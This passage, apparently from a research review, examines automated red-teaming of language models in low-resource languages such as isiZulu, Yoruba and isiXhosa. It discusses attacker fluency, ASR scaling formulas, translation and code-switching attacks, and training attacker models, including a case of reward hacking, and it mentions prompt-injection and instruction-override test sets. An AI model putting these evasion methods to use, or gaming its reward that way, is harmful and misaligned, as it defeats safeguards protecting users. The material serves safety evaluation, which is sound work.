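harmful answers = (measured ASR − f) ÷ (s − f)

If the measured ASR is 20%, s = 0.60 and f = 0.05, the corrected rate is about 27%. The tester has to estimate s and f separately for each language and target, because GPT-4.1's accuracy varied so much.

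The most direct test of the attacker is to send the same target three versions of a prompt with the same goal. A native speaker writes one, the attacker writes another directly in the low-resource language, and a translation system produces the third from the attacker's English. All three need the same strategy and number of attempts, or a better strategy could be mistaken for better writing. The judges should not know which version each answer came from.

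If only the attacker's own version fails, the attacker's writing is the likely cause. If all three versions get off-target answers, the target probably can't follow the language. If all three get clear refusals, the target's safeguards are working. With 100 goals and an ASR near 20%, each version's ASR has a margin of error of about 8 points, so detecting a smaller difference between versions could take several hundred goals.

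## Whether the attacker's language competence caps what red-teaming can find

If the controls show that a target understood the isiXhosa prompts and refused them, the tester knows how the target handles that attacker, but a more fluent one might still get through. How many more successful attacks a more fluent attacker would find depends on how steeply ASR rises with the attacker's ability, and the most detailed measurements of that come from English.

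### A formula for the capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, all in English. They used four attack methods in which a language model imitates a human red-teamer, and counted the best of up to 25 attempts at each harmful goal. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

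Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and ASR fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. The team describes the relationship with this formula:

logit(ASR) = k·δ + b, where δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The logit of a proportion p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds, so δ is the capability gap measured in log-odds. It is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the target is more capable. The slope k (median 1.73) determines how fast ASR changes with the gap, and b (median −0.79) determines the ASR when the gap is zero. At the median slope, halving the attacker's odds of answering a question correctly, with the target's unchanged, cuts the odds of a successful attack by 70%.

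The value of b is doubtful. The paper's appendix uses the same formula, but most of the intercepts it lists are positive, which does not fit a median of −0.79. When the attacker and target are equally capable, the formula predicts an ASR of 31% with −0.79 and 69% with +0.79. Its absolute predictions are therefore uncertain, but b does not affect how it ranks two attackers against the same target.

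Scores on the social-science questions best predicted an attacker's strength. That would make sense if persuasion depends on some understanding of people, though a correlation can't show that this knowledge makes the attacks work.

Some of the relationship may have little to do with persuasion, because Panfilov and colleagues counted badly formatted attacker output as a failed attack. A weak model could therefore score low for not following the output instructions. Some early Llama models did not fit the trend, and the law may not hold for attackers specially trained for red-teaming.

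### Putting language into the formula

The natural extension is to replace the English scores with each model's score in the language of the test. This is a hypothesis, and Panfilov and colleagues' English data can't confirm it. The scores below are invented, and the last column shows how much depends on the sign of b:

| Case | Attacker's score | Target's score | ASR if b = −0.79 | ASR if b = +0.79 |
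|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 0.70 | 17% | 51% |
| Attacker loses more | 0.35 | 0.60 | 7% | 27% |
| Both fall to the same level | 0.35 | 0.35 | 31% | 69% |

The attacker is equally weak in the second and third cases, but its predicted ASR is more than four times higher in the third (with the published b) because the target is just as weak. So a weak attacker doesn't necessarily make the test weak, since the result depends on whether the attacker or the target loses more ability when the test moves out of English.

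Real scores show that this varies a lot between languages. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) translated MMLU-Pro into 28 other languages and gave 36 models the same questions in each. The table applies the formula, with the published k and b, to attacks that nobody has run, with Qwen3-32B as the attacker and OpenAI's o4-mini as the target.

| Language | Qwen3-32B (attacker) | o4-mini (target) | Predicted ASR |
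|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 73.7% | 28% |
| Afrikaans | 65.9% | 73.5% | 20% |
| Kiswahili | 46.4% | 66.9% | 9% |
| Yoruba | 25.7% | 54.9% | 5% |
| isiZulu | 17.9% | 61.2% | 1.5% |
| Wolof | 26.1% | 24.1% | 35% |

In isiZulu, the attacker's competence drops sharply while the target's holds up fairly well. In Wolof, a language of Senegal, both drop sharply, and the predicted ASR is higher than in English. All these predictions use the same k and b, which assumes the target's safety training works equally well in every language. Even so, o4-mini would look about 19 times safer in isiZulu than in English, only because the attacker is weaker in isiZulu.

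### Reasons to distrust the predictions

The isiZulu figure is uncertain. Guessing among ten options gives about 10%, so a score of 17.9% is weak evidence of how much isiZulu the model knows. When Xuan and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering, it scored 35.2% in isiZulu and 74.9% in English. Those scores would raise the predicted isiZulu ASR to 7%. Some of the other scores must reflect something besides knowledge. InternLM3-8B, a small open model, got 0.0% in Czech, far below chance, and GPT-4o did worse in English (59.9%) than in German (69.6%). The scoring program probably could not read the format of some answers. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may lose less accuracy in African languages.

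A multiple-choice test mostly measures reading, but an attacker has to write. The translated questions also leave formulas and code unchanged, so a model may solve a physics problem in isiZulu without understanding every sentence. Scores on the social-science questions alone might work better, since those questions depend more on prose and the scores were already the best predictor in English.

Cuevas and colleagues' Llama attacks on India allow a rough check. Llama 3.1 70B, their second attacker, had an ASR of 71% in English and 29.5% in Hindi. *MMLU-ProX* does not list that model among its main results, but Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the same size, scored 65.7% in English and 55.4% in Hindi. If the targets performed as well in Hindi as in English, the formula would predict a fall from 71% to about 54%. The actual fall was more than twice as large. Llama may have written Hindi much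 worse than it read it, but its knowledge graphs may also have been worse, and the formula was not fitted to this attack method.

The formula also leaves out differences in safety training between languages. A target may understand Kiswahili well and still refuse less often in it, which would mean a higher b for Kiswahili. If b were higher by 1 (an invented amount), the predicted ASR in Kiswahili would rise from 9% to 22%, close to the English figure. Testing the extension properly would require running the same pairs of models in several languages and fitting k and b for each language.

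### The case for a cap

Yoruba has many proverbs with no direct English equivalent, and a speaker might use one to shame a listener into helping or to appeal to custom. An attacker model that hasn't learned the proverb won't use it, however many attempts it gets. Anyanwu and colleagues write that automated attackers still do worse than people where cultural nuance matters, partly because they lack the idioms and social norms needed for realistic prompts in low-resource languages.

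Weakness in the language limits the attacker's search as well as its writing, because the attacker also has to recognise a good argument. If its tenth draft is persuasive but it can't tell that draft from the other nine, it won't build on it. An evaluator model with equally poor isiXhosa may discard the draft before it reaches the target. The attacker also has to notice a partial concession in the target's reply to make use of it.

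Attackers may often lose more ability than targets do in low-resource languages, as in the isiZulu row. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Gemini 2.0 classified texts by topic in isiZulu, Kiswahili, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English, but translation into African languages, which also requires writing them, was much harder. A target that understands isiZulu prompts well enough to refuse them could therefore face an attacker that can hardly write them, even if the same model plays both parts. But the target also has to write isiZulu unless it answers in English, so its own poor isiZulu could make a harmful answer unusable.

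Some direct evidence comes from the failures of particular attackers, such as Llama's Hindi attacks and the Mixtral models whose Polish was too poor for the Polish team to use. Marx and Dunaiski's native speakers did better than machine translation, but this is less helpful as evidence because English testers gained about as much.

### Ways around the attacker's own limits

A translator can supply the language competence that the attacker lacks. In the formula, the attacker then keeps its English score and only the target's score falls. With Qwen3-32B at its English score of 71.8% and o4-mini at its Kiswahili score of 66.9%, the predicted ASR is 40% if the translation loses nothing. If translation made half of the successful attacks fail, the ASR would be 20%, still more than twice the 9% predicted for direct generation.

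How much of an attack survives depends heavily on the choice of translator. Skorobogat and colleagues also report average scores for their round-trip translations, on a scale where 100 means no errors:

| Model | High-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 79.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.0 | 27.8 |

Qwen3.5-397B came second on the low-resource chains, with 64.4. Gemini and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, both translate German well, but for the languages in the low-resource chains, such as Hausa or Quechua, Gemini is fairly good and GPT-OSS is nearly useless. Testers who translate an attacker's prompts are therefore limited by the translator's competence in the language. Translation helps most where a translation system is much better in the language than any attacker model willing to write the prompts.

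Planning can stay in English too. In STING, replacing the planner with a weaker one hurt the results far more than replacing the attacker, in both Telugu and English. However, Talokar and colleagues chose Qwen3-Next as the attacker partly for its strong multilingual support, so they largely avoided the problem of an attacker with poor command of the language.

Some attacks need little or no polished prose. Gradient-based searches such as GCG need none, though they require access to an open model. An attacker can also mix languages, using English where its vocabulary runs out. Anyanwu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which prompts that switched between languages raised success rates by nearly 47% over English-only prompts across ten models. *TukaBench* found no such advantage for GPT-4o over prompts in the African language alone. The two results don't contradict each other because the baselines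 differ, and mixed prompts may be more effective than English ones but no more effective than isiXhosa ones.

Training can also make an attacker more effective than its general ability would suggest. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, improved Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning:

1. A larger model turned each adversarial goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for judging the target's answers.
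2. Qwen3-8B wrote attacks from these materials and sent them to a target.
3. A judge model applied the rubric. A successful attack earned a high reward, a well-formed attack that failed earned a small one, and output that contained no readable attack earned the least.

The trained model wrote more effective attacks than the untrained one, including attacks for goals not seen in training. Training may not have changed its MMLU-Pro score, so a formula based on that score could badly underestimate its attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues did not test how much the result depends on the languages the original model knows. In isiXhosa the same training might go wrong if the judge reads the language poorly, because the attacker could learn to write whatever the judge mistakes for success.

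The nearest example outside English is in Turkish. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) trained small attackers with GFlowNets, a method meant to produce many different high-scoring outputs instead of a single best one. In 12 experiments with different attackers, targets and evaluators, the attackers reached high success rates in both Turkish and English, but the successful prompts were very similar to one another. A high ASR from such an attacker is evidence that the target has a weakness, but it gives very little information about how many others there are. Turkish also has far more text online than isiXhosa, so these attackers had much more to learn from than an isiXhosa attacker would.

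Human red-teamers do not always set the upper limit on what red-teaming can find either. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's specially trained attacker found more successful prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working) than human red-teamers did.

### A hard ceiling or a higher price

These workarounds are evidence against a hard cap, where the attacker could never draw out some harmful answers however long it tried. They are compatible with poor language skills only making the attacker's work harder, so that it finds the same weaknesses but needs more attempts, a better translator or more training. Panfilov and colleagues' formula implies only this added difficulty, because its predicted ASR falls as the gap widens but never reaches zero.

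If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker needs 57 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. At 1%, the attacker needs 230. A developer testing its own model by machine can easily run that many, but it could be too many for a human tester or for anyone whose account the provider may close after a few dozen suspicious messages.

A test with few attempts can't distinguish the two. Suppose that an attacker can only ever succeed on a share c of the goals, and that each attempt on those goals succeeds with probability p. After n attempts per goal, the expected ASR is c × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). Here are two invented attackers:

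| | Goals within reach (c) | Chance per attempt (p) | ASR after 25 attempts | ASR after 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling | 30% | 4% | 19% | 30% |
| High price | 80% | 1% | 18% | 74% |

Poor isiXhosa might limit which attacks an attacker can find, or it might only slow the attacker down. The two cases look the same after 25 attempts, the number that Panfilov and colleagues allowed. Only a much longer run shows whether the attacker has stopped finding anything new. A tester could run a weak and a fluent attacker for hundreds of attempts per goal and compare the goals on which each succeeds. If the weak one keeps catching up, its poor isiXhosa was only slowing it down. If it levels off while the fluent one keeps succeeding on new goals, there are arguments it can't produce.

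An attacker with a small vocabulary tends to repeat itself, so after a while further attempts add almost nothing. In practice, this limits what it can find, even if it could in principle have written every sentence it needs.

In languages that models handle fairly well, such as Telugu and Hindi, an attacker's weaker competence seems to make red-teaming take more effort rather than limit what it can find. STING's attacker did about as well in Telugu as in English, and persuasive prompts remained largely effective when Google translated them into Hindi. A practical limit is more plausible for direct generation in a language like isiXhosa, but nobody has run the long tests that would confirm it. A good translator would probably raise that limit without removing it, because proverbs and local disputes missing from the English prompts would also be missing from the translations.

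### What a clean result allows a tester to claim

A successful attack is evidence of a weakness even if the prompt is badly written. If a clumsy isiZulu prompt gets a harmful answer, the target is unsafe in isiZulu, and the only serious doubt is whether the judge was wrong to label the answer harmful. If no attack succeeds, the target may be safe, or the attacker may not write isiZulu well enough to expose its weaknesses.

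If an attacker fails on all 100 goals, the usual statistical bound puts its true ASR below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The bound applies to that attacker, using the same methods and number of attempts on similar goals. It extends at most to attackers that are no more fluent or capable. Even that extension is doubtful, because odd or garbled wording sometimes gets past a target that refuses the plain request, so a less fluent attacker may occasionally succeed where a more fluent one failed.

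The bound doesn't cover the people a developer should worry about most. Someone in Durban who writes to a chatbot in isiZulu for help with fraud has probably spoken the language since childhood. That person may do much better than a barely competent attacker model, so a test with such a model is weak evidence of what they could do. Native speakers also differ widely in skill, as Marx and Dunaiski's isiZulu testers did, so a clean result from one of them applies only to people of about the same skill.

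A tester can learn little from some clean results, because the attacker was likely to fail even if a more competent one could have got through. Under the language-specific formula, Qwen3-32B has a 1.5% chance per goal of succeeding against o4-mini in isiZulu. On a test of 50 goals, it would then have about an even chance (48%) of finding nothing, whereas at its English rate of 28% that result would be almost impossible.

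Even a fluent attacker can miss weaknesses. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examined PAIR and one other family of attacks under many settings. In both, the most successful settings missed prompts that other settings broke, for example a different template or a deeper search. A developer who fixes only the weaknesses found by the most successful settings leaves the others open. The paper recommends reporting success across the range of settings. In a low-resource language such as isiXhosa, an attacker's poor fluency adds to this problem, because it affects every setting, and all of them may miss the same arguments.

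Comparisons between languages need the same caution. Developers can't conclude that a model is as safe in isiZulu as in English just because the same automated test gave a similar or lower ASR in isiZulu. The attacker model is, for practical purposes, much weaker when it writes prompts in isiZulu, so the two tests are not equivalent.

A defensible claim would be that Qwen3-32B, writing directly in isiZulu with 25 attempts per goal, drew no harmful answers from the target on 100 named goals. Saying that the target is safe in isiZulu goes much further. Even the narrower claim goes out of date when an open model with better isiZulu is released, because anyone can use that model as an attacker and the unchanged target may start to fail.

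## Ways to improve test prompts in low-resource languages

Better prompts would let testers draw stronger conclusions, but they take more work than machine-translating an English test set. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a machine-translated test that took about two hours on one consumer computer. An open translation model put 100 harmful English requests into Hindi, Kiswahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama 3.1 8B answered them, and a small version of Llama Guard judged the answers. Excluding the 25 copyright requests, which measured capability instead of safety, Llama gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages (9.3%) were unsafe.

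The test was enough to show a gap between English and the other five languages as a group, but not to rank the five, because each drew only five to eight unsafe answers. A test like this also can't show how the target handles a well-written role-play or a local rumour, which would need better writing or better material.

### Rewriting a translation

One way to improve a translated prompt is to have a language model rewrite it. Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Asking*, did this to produce better training data. They tested no attacks, but they wanted to remove stiff phrasing and foreign subject matter, which are also common faults in translated attacks. Their method had four steps:

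1. They collected 187,000 English prompts from real users and machine-translated samples of 10,000 into 12 European languages, from German and Spanish to Latvian, Basque and Welsh.
2. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, rewrote the translations to sound natural.
3. Gemma then rewrote the natural versions again, either to fit the local culture or to make the task harder.
4. Gemma answered each set of prompts, and the team trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on each set with its answers.

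In a German example, a question about Thanksgiving food first becomes one about Erntedankfest, the German harvest festival. The cultural version asks about Christmas in Germany instead.

The first two columns below describe the prompts. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and variety is the share of word sequences that are unique. The last two columns describe the models trained on the prompts. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred their creative writing to that of the model trained on plain translations.

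| Prompts | Perplexity | Variety | Maths accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 15.34 | 0.88 | 56.2% | – |
| Natural | 14.06 | 0.90 | 56.5% | 63.8% |
| Natural and cultural | 12.11 | 0.89 | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Natural and harder | 3.13 | 0.77 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Half cultural, half harder | 4.52 | 0.82 | 67.3% | 66.9% |

Natural phrasing alone improved creative writing but hardly affected maths. The largest gains came from changing what the prompts asked. But a tester who does this is no longer testing the same request, which is also a drawback of the culturally adapted attacks of Choi and colleagues.

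The perplexity scores are weak evidence that the prompts read naturally. They came from the base version of the model that did the rewriting, which may assign lower perplexity to that model's phrasing. The harder prompts were also almost five times as long as the translations, and their added constraints often followed the same template. The length and repetition probably explain part of the low perplexity. The repetition also made the prompts less varied, which is a drawback for red-teaming.

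The method was less reliable in the languages with the least data. In Basque and Welsh, the model trained on natural prompts did worse at maths than the one trained on plain translations. People compared the final models' writing in only two languages, both high-resource. Mora and colleagues did not test languages that models barely support, because they consider it obvious that the method would fail there. A model must be able to write a language such as isiXhosa before it can repair text in it.

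A rewriting model may also refuse or soften an attack, as translators sometimes do, so a native speaker would have to check that the harmful intent is still there.

Some faults have a simpler fix. In the safety institutes' multilingual test that Vij and colleagues describe, an English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay translation used a neutral word for copying. The Malay team suggests agreeing on a list of key verbs and nouns before translating, so that they have the same connotations in every language. This takes very little work and would catch a softened verb that an automatic similarity score might miss.

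### Training a better attacker

A tester can also look for an attacker model with a better command of the language. The Polish team replaced Mixtral with Bielik for this reason, and *TukaBench* did the same for translation into Yoruba. But a developer's list of supported languages is not a reliable guide. Aya 101 covers 101 languages, about half of them low-resource, yet it understood few of the Yoruba prompts that Anyanwu and colleagues sent it. Having native speakers rate a few dozen sample prompts would be an inexpensive check before a tester commits to an attacker.

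The fluent models often refuse to write attacks, and training may solve this problem. Padmakumar and colleagues, a team at the chip company NVIDIA, deliberately applied their reinforcement learning to an ordinary version of Qwen3-8B, complete with its safety training, instead of to an "uncensored" one. ASR here is the average share of attacks that succeeded:

| Attacker | Goals used in training | New goals |
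|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Best version on the validation set | 85% | 29.4% |
| Version trained against Qwen3-8B as the target | Not given | 37.8% |

The two columns are not comparable because they were scored in different ways. A large language model scored the attacks on familiar goals, while mostly rule-based detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool, scored those on new goals. The gain on new goals is much smaller, but it is better evidence of general skill. After training, the model's successful attacks were also slightly less varied on average.

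In principle, a tester could take whichever open model writes the best isiXhosa and train it to write attacks, even if it initially refused. Padmakumar and colleagues did not try this; they trained and tested only for attacks in English. Some attacks were in other languages, but only because the instructions sometimes suggested switching languages to disguise the attack.

The reward is the part most likely to go wrong. In early experiments, the team rewarded an attacker directly for triggering a single garak detector. Its attacks were simpler, and it more often earned the reward without achieving the real goal (reward hacking). Detailed instructions and varied judging criteria seem to have prevented this in the final version, but the risk would return with a judge that is poor at isiXhosa. The reward also ignores style, so training would make the attacker's isiXhosa more natural only if natural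 prompts happened to succeed more often.

### Mixing languages in one prompt

Some tests don't need fluent prose. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, built prompts that switch languages within a sentence. For each of MultiJail's 315 prompts, they had GPT-4o combine the ten language versions into one. The combined prompts contained almost eight languages on average, and English made up about a fifth of the tokens.

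A prompt that mixes eight languages can't have the wrong register or sound like a translation from English, because nobody can say what a natural sentence in eight languages sounds like. Yoo and colleagues similarly argue that mixed text is inherently incomplete, which eases concerns about its quality. The attacker can also use a word from any language when it lacks the right one. This made the method cheap, although the main test set still relied on the human translations in MultiJail.

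The targets were ten models from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was unsafe and whether it showed that the target had understood. These are averages for the six models in the paper's main results:

| | English | Javanese | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers (ASR) | 14.2% | 26.0% | 30.4% |
| Prompts understood | 92.8% | 63.2% | 74.4% |
| ASR divided by comprehension | 15% | 41% | 41% |

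The mixed prompts did far better than the English ones but only slightly better than the Javanese ones. The last row suggests that the small advantage over Javanese comes from comprehension, since the targets understood more of the mixed prompts and the advantage disappears after adjusting for this. The adjustment is rough because an answer can count as unsafe even if the target misread the prompt, but the result fits the *TukaBench* results for GPT-4o with English mixed into African languages.

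(The 46.7% gain over English in the paper's abstract, which Anyanwu and colleagues cite, is hard to reconcile with these six models, whose average ASR more than doubled.)

Mixed-language prompts show that a target's safeguards can fail on unusual text. They reveal little about how the target would respond to someone who writes in Javanese, because hardly anyone combines eight languages in a sentence. They also can't test whether the target would comply with a request that uses a Javanese proverb, a respectful form of address or a well-told story. Mixtures of two languages that people do combine, such as Yoruba and English, are more realistic, but native speakers can tell whether the mixture is natural, so the attacker model's fluency matters again.

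Clumsy prompts are still useful in a test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing combinations of language, culture and fluency, since testing only with fluent speakers would miss some of the ways people attack a model. For example, someone who speaks no isiZulu can paste a request into a translator. A tester who has paid for better prompts should keep the machine-translated ones and report their results separately.

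### Native speakers as authors, editors and raters

Native speakers can supply fluency, tone and local knowledge together. The Frontier Model Forum says they should be the ones who try to draw out harmful answers in their languages. Their time is expensive, and a tester can use it in three ways. Rating a sample of prompts takes the least time and shows whether the rest are usable. Editing prompts fixes the language but keeps the English idea. Writing new prompts takes the most time, but it is the only way of the three that reliably produces ideas that did not start in English.

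The measured benefit of repairing translations is less certain than one would expect, because the English speakers in Marx and Dunaiski's study gained about as much without having any to repair.

*Amplify Initiative* (Rashid et al., 2025) describes a large attempt to write prompts from scratch. Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda recruited doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. The organisers trained 259 people in workshops and through an Android app. Participants used the app to write prompts, label them by topic, and check whether a prompt was too similar to one already in the collection. In total, 155 people contributed 8,091 prompts in seven languages, about 52 per person.

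The prompts contain material that an English test set would almost certainly lack. One is about a belief in Uganda that brushing the teeth with charcoal prevents chronic disease, and another is about a healing dance from southern Malawi. The prompts average 58 words, which is longer than most bare requests.

As a test of low-resource languages, the collection is smaller than it looks. More than 60% of the prompts are in English, which leaves at most about 3,200 for Akan, Chichewa, Igbo, Kiswahili, Luganda and Nigerian Pidgin together. The organisers also describe several practical problems:

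- Experienced professionals had little time, so the team recruited younger ones, and the quality of the prompts dropped slightly.
- Some participants found ideas such as implicit bias hard to grasp, and training videos alone may not be enough.
- In Uganda, some feared repercussions if they wrote prompts about sexual orientation, so the collection may avoid certain subjects.
- Checking prompts in Luganda and Igbo was difficult because these languages have few digital dictionaries or other language tools.
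- Many participants would have been more comfortable speaking than writing.

Rashid and colleagues call the prompts adversarial but report no attack success rate. Many are sincere-sounding questions about a rumour or a stereotype, such as whether men should ever cry. These can test whether a model repeats misinformation, but not whether it would resist a skilled persuader writing in Igbo. Subject experts also aren't necessarily good at writing jailbreaks, and Anyanwu and colleagues note that qualified red-teamers are especially scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Tests about weapons or cyberattacks are even harder to staff, because the Frontier Model Forum wants both native fluency and technical expertise.

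Another advantage of new prompts over translated ones is that the target is less likely to have been trained on them. Claude 3 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to only 3.2% of the mixed-language prompts, and Yoo and colleagues suspect that its developer had trained it on the English originals. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translations of older English test sets can have the same problem. It recommends keeping some prompts private and replacing them regularly, so even a good set written by native speakers will keep needing new prompts.

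### What safety institutes do

Several governments' AI testing institutes have published three joint exercises. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with a pilot in late 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. The pilot included a benchmark in fourteen languages, which measured knowledge and contained no attacks. The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safety in ten languages. The third, in July 2025, examined agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later published exercise.

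The second exercise is the most relevant here. It covered English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, the only African language. The institutes took 699 prompts from three existing sets, including 251 attempts to override a model's instructions. People and machines translated the prompts, and native speakers checked the results. No attacker model revised the prompts after a refusal, so the exercise tested translated attacks and not automated red-teaming.

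Vij and colleagues describe the quality of the prompts in words, language by language, instead of scoring it. The descriptions are frank and show how much work a checked translation can still need:

- The translation system kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, so its output needed heavy editing.
- The Farsi prompts were formal, although people may well chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is very different.
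- Some Telugu prompts had gone from Japanese to English to Telugu, so they could inherit mistakes from the first translation. One native speaker edited the Telugu prompts and also judged the answers.
- A Cantonese prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the evaluators were applying Canadian law and the poem's copyright had expired there.

The translation rules caused some of the trouble with English names because they required translators to leave proper names unchanged. Ideally, the participants would have rewritten the prompts for each language and culture, but they warned that this would make the prompts hard to compare across languages. One solution would be to use a shared translated set for comparisons and a separate local set to look for weaknesses.

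### What developers should report

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe how they tested them. In its summary of the tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists multilingual work among the capabilities it evaluated. A good result on a capability test shows that a model can work in a language, but not whether it is safe in that language. A more capable model may give more usable answers to harmful requests.

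The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately for each language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack, and reporting how often the raters disagreed. For low-resource languages, readers also need to know who wrote the prompts, whether a native speaker edited them, and what share the raters found clear and natural.

No developer can test thoroughly in every language. The Forum suggests tiers, with full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum standard of safety for low-resource ones. It also suggests running jailbreak tests in more languages, because an attacker can choose any language, including one that few of the model's ordinary users speak.
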